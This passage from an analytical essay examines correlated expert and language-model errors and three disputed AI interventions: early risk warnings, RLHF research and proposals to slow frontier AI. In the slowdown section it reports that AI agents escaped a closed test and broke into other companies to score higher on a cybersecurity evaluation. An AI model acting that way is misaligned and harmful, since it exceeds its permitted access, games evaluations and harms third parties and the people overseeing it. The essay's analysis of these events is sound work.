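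The two sets of papers have become more similar over time, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to the typical ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may explain some of the recent change, by making all academic prose more alike. Their method measures what people write about, so it doesn't show whether the two groups influence each other or make correlated errors. Still, an ethics researcher who concludes that a company's safety tests are unreliable has probably reached that view in a different way from a safety researcher, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two safety researchers.

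Isolation between research groups can create independent evidence. Transformer reports complaints that newcomers to interpretability research keep reinventing methods that language-processing researchers already had. This wastes effort, but if two groups that do not read each other arrive at the same method, that is some reason to think the method is good.

### Asking several language models

A funder who asks five language models the same question may get fewer than five independent opinions, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models chose at random among three wrong options, the figure would be about 33%. Models from the same company or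 with the same architecture tended to make similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies and architectures.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies, so these figures may not hold for the newer ones. But the trend with capability gives no reason to expect the newer models' mistakes to be more independent.

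Both studies relied largely on questions with known answers. Models may be even less independent on questions such as whether an AI campaign does more good than harm. They have learned from much of the same public writing, including essays that a funder's human advisers have read. If a model and a researcher both repeat an argument from LessWrong, the funder has heard one argument twice. A model is more useful to the funder for finding objections she can check than as an extra vote.

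### Estimating how dependent the perspectives are

A funder can start by asking each adviser what their opinion is based on and what would change it. Suppose eight people recommend a campaign. Five of them rely on the same opinion poll, two on a memo by the same consultant, and one on her own experience of running a similar campaign. The funder has three main sources rather than eight, and a flaw in the poll would undermine five of the recommendations. But five people who read the poll are more useful than one, because any of them might have noticed that it asked a leading question. People also forget where their beliefs came from, so a funder who uses this method will usually underestimate how much the advisers' opinions depend on shared sources.

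The funder can also ask for written estimates before the advisers talk to one another. This keeps the most senior person from influencing the rest and lets her see how much they differ. The advisers can then discuss their estimates, and should if one of them has evidence the others lack. Sharing evidence before acting is also one of the remedies for the unilateralist's curse. If she collects a second round after the discussion, she can ask advisers who changed their estimates whether they had learned a new fact or had only seen that they were in the minority. Collecting estimates privately does not remove the influence of what the advisers had read beforehand.

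Someone consulting several advisers can roughly estimate the correlation between their errors from past predictions whose outcomes are known. If two advisers' errors on 20 past questions have a correlation of 0.5, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Ten advisers would be equivalent to about five independent ones if the correlation were 0.1, and to little more than one if it were 0.8. The advisers may also have had more varied information about questions with known outcomes, such as whether a bill passed, than they have about the long-term effects of AI, so their errors about AI may be more correlated than their record suggests.

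Outsiders can be valuable even if they know much less. Suppose a funder has five advisers from one community, each with a standard error of 1, and any two advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.7. The average of their estimates has a variance of 0.76. A sixth adviser like them would only reduce this to 0.75. An independent outsider with a standard error of 2 would reduce it to about 0.64, if the funder gave the outsider's estimate about 16% of the weight. Even an outsider with a standard error of 4 would help more than the sixth insider.

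This holds only if the outsider's errors are independent and not biased in their own way. A critic of AI safety who has read only other critics may be as predictable as any insider. An outsider can also be wrong more often than right about a technical matter, and then her vote makes the result worse. The funder could ask outsiders about the parts of the question they know best. For a campaign on AI legislation, a former legislator can judge whether voters' letters would look genuine, and a social scientist can judge whether the poll supports its conclusion, even if neither has a view on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

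## Three AI interventions whose sign has been disputed

The error rates and correlations in real decisions about AI are unknown, but some of these decisions left a record of what people thought at the time. People have argued at length about whether three of them did good or harm: early warnings about advanced AI, research on training models with human feedback, and proposals to slow the development of the most capable systems.

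### Early warnings

Before 2015, people who feared advanced AI had to decide how widely to say so. They had good reason to speak, because hardly anyone was working on the problem and so one new researcher or donor could make a large difference. Ordinary morality also favours telling people about a danger that might kill them.

The main reason for silence was that a persuasive account of how powerful AI could become also gives people a reason to build it. Bostrom had named this kind of danger in 2011. But many AI researchers thought the subject was not worth their time, which made warnings look pointless rather than dangerous.

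The history of nuclear physics offers evidence for both sides of the dispute. In the 1940s Leo Szilard and other physicists withheld from publication results that might have helped Germany. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suggests that AI journals could similarly confirm a result without releasing its details. But Szilard had also helped write the 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, which helped start the American project to build one.

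Someone weighing these perspectives would probably have compromised by explaining the danger to able and influential people without trying to alarm the public. The AI safety community did roughly this. The compromise was conventional only within that small group, since most AI researchers ignored the subject and most of the public had never heard the argument.

The warnings brought money and talent into safety work, including the grants Karnofsky oversaw, but Bostrom's 2014 book also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. Grace notes that by 2022 many people from AI safety had gone into making AI more capable, and some were running organisations that did so.

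The compromise may have made this more likely. An investor or a gifted engineer who hears that superintelligence is possible can start an AI company, while a voter in Iowa can't. Weighing perspectives that differed only on how publicly to speak would not have revealed that the less public option reached the people most able to build the technology.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he joined the field in 2014 because he expected AI to speed up medical research, and came to see its risks afterwards. Concern about those risks led him to found another company at the frontier, which he hoped could make the whole industry more careful by being careful itself. For example, Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then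 take more interest in the practice. He concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but believes that Anthropic's record supports the strategy.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic leads its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, which he considers badly inadequate. Several of McLean's interviewees had similar doubts about the leading AI companies. Amodei knows more than they do about how rivals responded to Anthropic, but he also has more reason to approve of that influence, because he has just sold shares in his company to the public.

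People can agree on what the warnings caused and still disagree on whether they helped. Suppose that without the warnings, 20 people would have worked on safety for the 15 years before the first dangerous system, a total of 300 person-years. With the warnings, the system arrives three years sooner, but 100 people work on safety for those 12 years, a total of 1,200 person-years. The warnings helped if safety depends on research, but did harm if it depends on governments having 15 years to agree on inspections.

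Nobody can know what would have happened without Bostrom's book. AI was already improving quickly enough to attract Amodei, so other founders might have started similar companies a little later, perhaps with less interest in safety.

### Training models with human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second would rate highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

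He expected the basic method to have problems, because people can't always tell whether an action is harmful and a model might behave well only until it was too late to correct it. But his proposed improvements, including debate between AI systems in front of a human judge, used much of the same machinery. He thought researchers would take the harder problems seriously only after someone had made the simple version work.

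Most perspectives available in 2017 either favoured the research or gave no reason to fear it. Other sciences mostly advance by solving real problems one at a time, which counted in its favour. Most machine-learning researchers Christiano had talked to, and many safety researchers, doubted that training on expensive human judgements was practical. If they were right, the work would be wasted but would not speed anything up. It also seemed that if the method were likely to make AI much more profitable, companies with no interest in safety would already be pursuing it. One commenter on the post recalled Christiano making this argument, but said he might be misremembering.

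The opposing argument was that more useful AI attracts more money, which brings dangerous AI sooner. The commenter had been making it for about two years, so he started around the time Christiano left OpenAI, when Christiano's part in the research was over. A cluster thinker in 2017 would probably have supported the project. Most people following convention would have too, once they believed it could work, because companies normally try to make their products more useful and safety researchers normally approve of work on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend). Christiano warns against assuming that progress in RLHF is automatically progress in alignment.

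In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with human feedback. It had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months later. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited most of its success to human feedback. Christiano thought that the easy chat interface mattered more, and that training on written examples of good dialogue would have worked about as well as human feedback.

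Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, soon provided some evidence. A later commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* called Sydney "economically unviable" and cited a guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If the guess was right, RLHF had considerable commercial value. But nobody in the discussion claimed to know how Microsoft had trained Sydney.

The two sides came closer once they compared figures. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have had an effect of that size, and estimated that such an increase would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. He thought that not releasing ChatGPT at all might have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, and he put the effect of his own work between 2017 and 2020 at a few days. The critic thought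 that money attracted by ChatGPT was three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards human-level AI. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by that factor gives about three to ten weeks.

Whether RLHF research was worth the lost time depends on how much that time would have reduced risk. Suppose an extra year before the first dangerous systems would lower the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points. Losing ten weeks would then raise it by about one point, and losing three days by about 0.04 points. To be worth the lost time, the research would have to lower the risk by more than that through its contribution to safety, which nobody has measured.

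The weeks may also differ in value. If ChatGPT only brought the whole sequence of later models forward, the final period before dangerous systems would be as long as before, and the world would lose some quiet weeks from around 2018. Christiano thinks little useful safety work was happening then, and that most of it will come when researchers can study systems close to being dangerous. But if ChatGPT started a race that made companies less careful for years, the final period would be shorter and more hurried. The critic thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference in this way. That possibility could dominate the calculation, and a weight limit would restrict its influence.

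Another commenter argued that Christiano's work was neutral if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and harmful if they would not have. Christiano answered that doing something earlier and differently still matters, and that any harm must be weighed against the benefits. His logic is right, because if somebody else would have done the same research a year later, both the acceleration and the safety benefit come from having it a year sooner. That lowers the stakes but doesn't show which effect is larger.

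Critics also feared that feedback would train away visible faults and leave hidden ones. Christiano replied that researchers could still study models trained without feedback, and that companies would otherwise find other superficial fixes.

Events since then have not settled the dispute. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls today's models a gold mine for learning how to build AI well, and compares studying alignment on 2023 models to studying human psychology in bacteria. This supports Christiano's view that early weeks were worth little. But Amodei was Christiano's manager at OpenAI and persuaded him to use real human judgements instead of simulated ones, so Amodei's agreement is not independent evidence. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence.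 If Lifland is right, the benefits Christiano hoped for have yet to arrive.

Many people now acknowledge that safety research and commercial progress overlap. Maharaj raised a similar concern about interpretability in 2025. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a late 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee, mentions in passing that alignment and interpretability research can also improve capabilities. This confirms that the effect the critics identified is real, but not that it outweighed the benefits.

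### Slowing frontier development

In December 2022 Grace wrote that people around her who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it down. They were happy to avoid speeding AI up but seemed to treat actively slowing it down as almost taboo. Under the reversal test, they needed to explain why the existing pace was about right.

She discusses at least ten of their explanations. A slowdown might mostly restrain the United States and its more careful companies, letting reckless ones finish first. Coordinating the world seemed impossible, and regulators would not understand the technology. Campaigning for a slowdown might turn AI researchers against the safety community. Some people thought faster progress would be smoother and so safer, or that advanced AI would reduce other threats to humanity.

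A cluster thinker who counted these reasons would have rejected a slowdown, but several of them share the assumption that American safety advocates would be acting alone. Grace points out that people outside that community could campaign without betraying friends, and that China could propose a mutual slowdown. She also sees a double standard among the safety advocates, who had spent about fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence yet considered it too ambitious to persuade others not to build a dangerous one.

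There was more precedent for slowing a technology than they assumed. Grace lists valuable technologies that people have restrained for safety or ethical reasons, including human cloning, nuclear energy and geoengineering. The list shows that restraint is possible but doesn't establish that it is good. One entry is a ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which American regulators kept in place from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year.

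She used simple games to test the claim that countries have to race. Two players each have ten units of wealth, and building AI costs one unit. If only one builds, it takes the other's ten units. But if anyone builds, there is some probability *p* that both lose everything. Grace works this out for *p* = 50%, and the general payoffs to one player are:

| | The other holds back | The other builds |
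|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | 9 − 20*p* | −1 − 10*p* |

If *p* is below 45%, building is better whatever the other player does. Above 90%, holding back is always better. Between 45% and 90%, each player should do what the other does, so both would hold back if each could trust the other.

Grace cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5–10% chance that AI would cause human extinction. On these payoffs, that would favour building. But extinction is far worse than losing a contest, and if it counts as a loss of 1,000 units instead of ten, building alone is worthwhile only when *p* is below about 0.9%. The upper threshold stays at 90%, because in this game a player who holds back while the other builds faces the same risk of extinction. At 5–10%, each player should therefore match the other, and the main problem is establishing trust. This assumes that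 a second builder adds no danger; if it did, the case for holding back would be stronger.

In another of her models, players divide their effort between safety and speed, and half of each player's safety work also helps the other. In her example, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival spends nothing on safety, yet a player does best by putting everything into safety, because making the rival half safe is worth more than the lost chance of winning. She considers these models flawed, but they show that the race argument was less robust than its popularity suggested.

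Grace had no firm view on whether anyone should try to slow AI. She thought the first guess should be "probably", and that people should think much harder before ruling it out. Someone who used cluster thinking only for the final decision could have followed that advice, but someone who used it to choose what to investigate would probably have dropped the subject.

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Companies did not pause. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. That is a good argument about laboratory research, but people could have used the time to set up inspections or negotiate with other countries.

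Three years later, people in the industry were asking for that groundwork. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a closed test and broken into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026).

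The letter is weaker support for slowing than the number of signatures suggests. Its signers wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, which someone could support while opposing a slowdown now. OpenAI said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith had already listed the ability to slow down, which he calls capability restraint, among three things that make advanced AI safer. The signers also worked for a few companies and had heard about the same incident, so they were far from 1,200 independent perspectives.

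Amodei went further that September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. According to Semafor, he had written in January that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. He said his position had changed because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because a more capable group of agents like OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. He proposed starting with outside evaluators in each company, followed by coordination among companies in democracies and then agreements with authoritarian governments.

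By late September the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceXAI had also endorsed some form of slowdown, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). They did not all mean the same thing. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That might reduce misuse by customers but would do little about agents that escape during testing.

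On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation that included a waiting period before companies could use a powerful new model to develop its successors. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait, while Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days for the law. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. Two members of Congress had proposed banning superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

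Development had not clearly slowed by then. Hyperdimensional cites a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. So there are no results of a slowdown to examine, and the new support for one is evidence only of what people think.

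### How a slowdown could backfire

A slowdown could protect the companies already in front. A researcher at a smaller institute told NPR that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever had the strongest model dominate the market. Four customers also sued the leading companies, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race for market share is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race when its chief executive proposed to manage it. Smaller companies, in turn, have an interest in opposing a slowdown. They may be right that it would reduce competition, but less competition could still make AI safer if it reduced the pressure to cut corners.

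A slowdown could also let China take the lead. This can happen together with the harm to smaller firms if a freeze binds every American company and no Chinese one. But smaller firms gain if the freeze binds only the leading companies, and China has less chance to pull ahead if it joins. A funder who counts both objections without asking what kind of slowdown is proposed may include one that doesn't apply.

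ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. It argues that if American companies held new models back from the public for longer, Chinese companies would have less to copy, and the gap might stay the same or widen. Limits on computing power would shrink America's lead but probably not eliminate it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, similarly thinks the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times China's computing power for AI. He considers several ways this could fail, including a breakdown of export controls.

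These estimates weaken the objection to a short slowdown more than the objection to a long one. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead. He therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. On his view, a one- or two-year slowdown could be too short to make superintelligence safe but still help with negotiations.

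The US and Chinese governments each treated a slowdown as benefiting the other, which made agreement look difficult. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, President Trump wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China", while China called the proposal a Cold War tactic. That autumn, the two governments nevertheless set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

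Some objections would apply even without foreign rivals. Christiano argued in 2023 that if companies spend less on training now, they can increase their spending faster later, so progress would be more sudden when it resumed. Hyperdimensional argues against banning the use of AI to improve AI, because companies rely on AI to monitor their agents and to do safety research, and a ban could also hold back medicine. It supports keeping humans in control and placing external evaluators in companies. These objections count against particular designs, such as a temporary limit on spending or a broad ban on AI-assisted research, but much less against a longer wait before using a new model to build the next one.

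### What each group treated as normal

The conventional choice differed between groups in all three cases and changed over time in at least one.

| | AI safety community | AI companies and researchers | Public and politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings, before 2015 | Speak to influential people | Mostly ignore the subject | Mostly unaware |
| Human feedback, 2017 | Many doubted it was practical | Most doubted it was practical | Mostly unaware |
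| Slowing AI, 2022 | Mostly dismissed it | Kept building | Few had heard the arguments |
| Slowing AI, late 2026 | Widely discussed, with disagreement about how far to go | Leading executives in favour, smaller companies often opposed | Most Americans wanted safety rules, the president opposed a slowdown, and some legislators wanted a ban |

In the case of early warnings, the safety community's caution may have prevented some harm by keeping its ideas from a wider audience. But the warnings still helped inspire new AI companies, which was the harm people feared. AI researchers' habit of ignoring the subject also delayed Karnofsky's investment in safety by years, though whether that investment did more good than harm is part of the dispute.

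Following convention gave little protection against the risk that RLHF would do harm by speeding up AI. Experts' doubts that it would work might have stopped it, but those doubts were unrelated to acceleration. Once the method worked, companies had strong reasons to adopt it. A cluster thinker who relied on expert opinion and the usual path of scientific progress would have supported the research, which would have been an error of commission if it was harmful, while someone who let the argument about acceleration decide would have opposed it, an error of omission if it was beneficial.

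Slowing AI is the clearest case of convention keeping people from examining an option. Grace's friends treated the idea as unacceptable before anyone had shown that it was bad, and some of their objections were weaker than they thought. The public may have been more willing to listen. Grace had no trouble discussing AI risk with strangers, though a few conversations are weak evidence of what a whole country thinks. Convention delayed serious discussion of slowing AI, which may or may not have been a good option.

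The later change in opinion was partly a response to evidence that AI agents had broken into real companies and that AI was doing more of the work of building AI. But a cluster thinker who relied on the opinions of AI executives would have suddenly found the case for slowing stronger in September 2026, two months after the break-ins, despite little new evidence about whether a slowdown would backfire. She would have done better to ask what the executives had learned than to count how many had changed their minds.

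These cases can't show how often cluster thinking gets the sign right. People still argue about the correct answer in each, so nobody can score them, and people remember these cases because they were disputed. The cases also overlap, because Amodei played a part in all three. Even if cluster thinking had clearly been right about three unrelated decisions, a method that is right only half the time would get all three right one time in eight.
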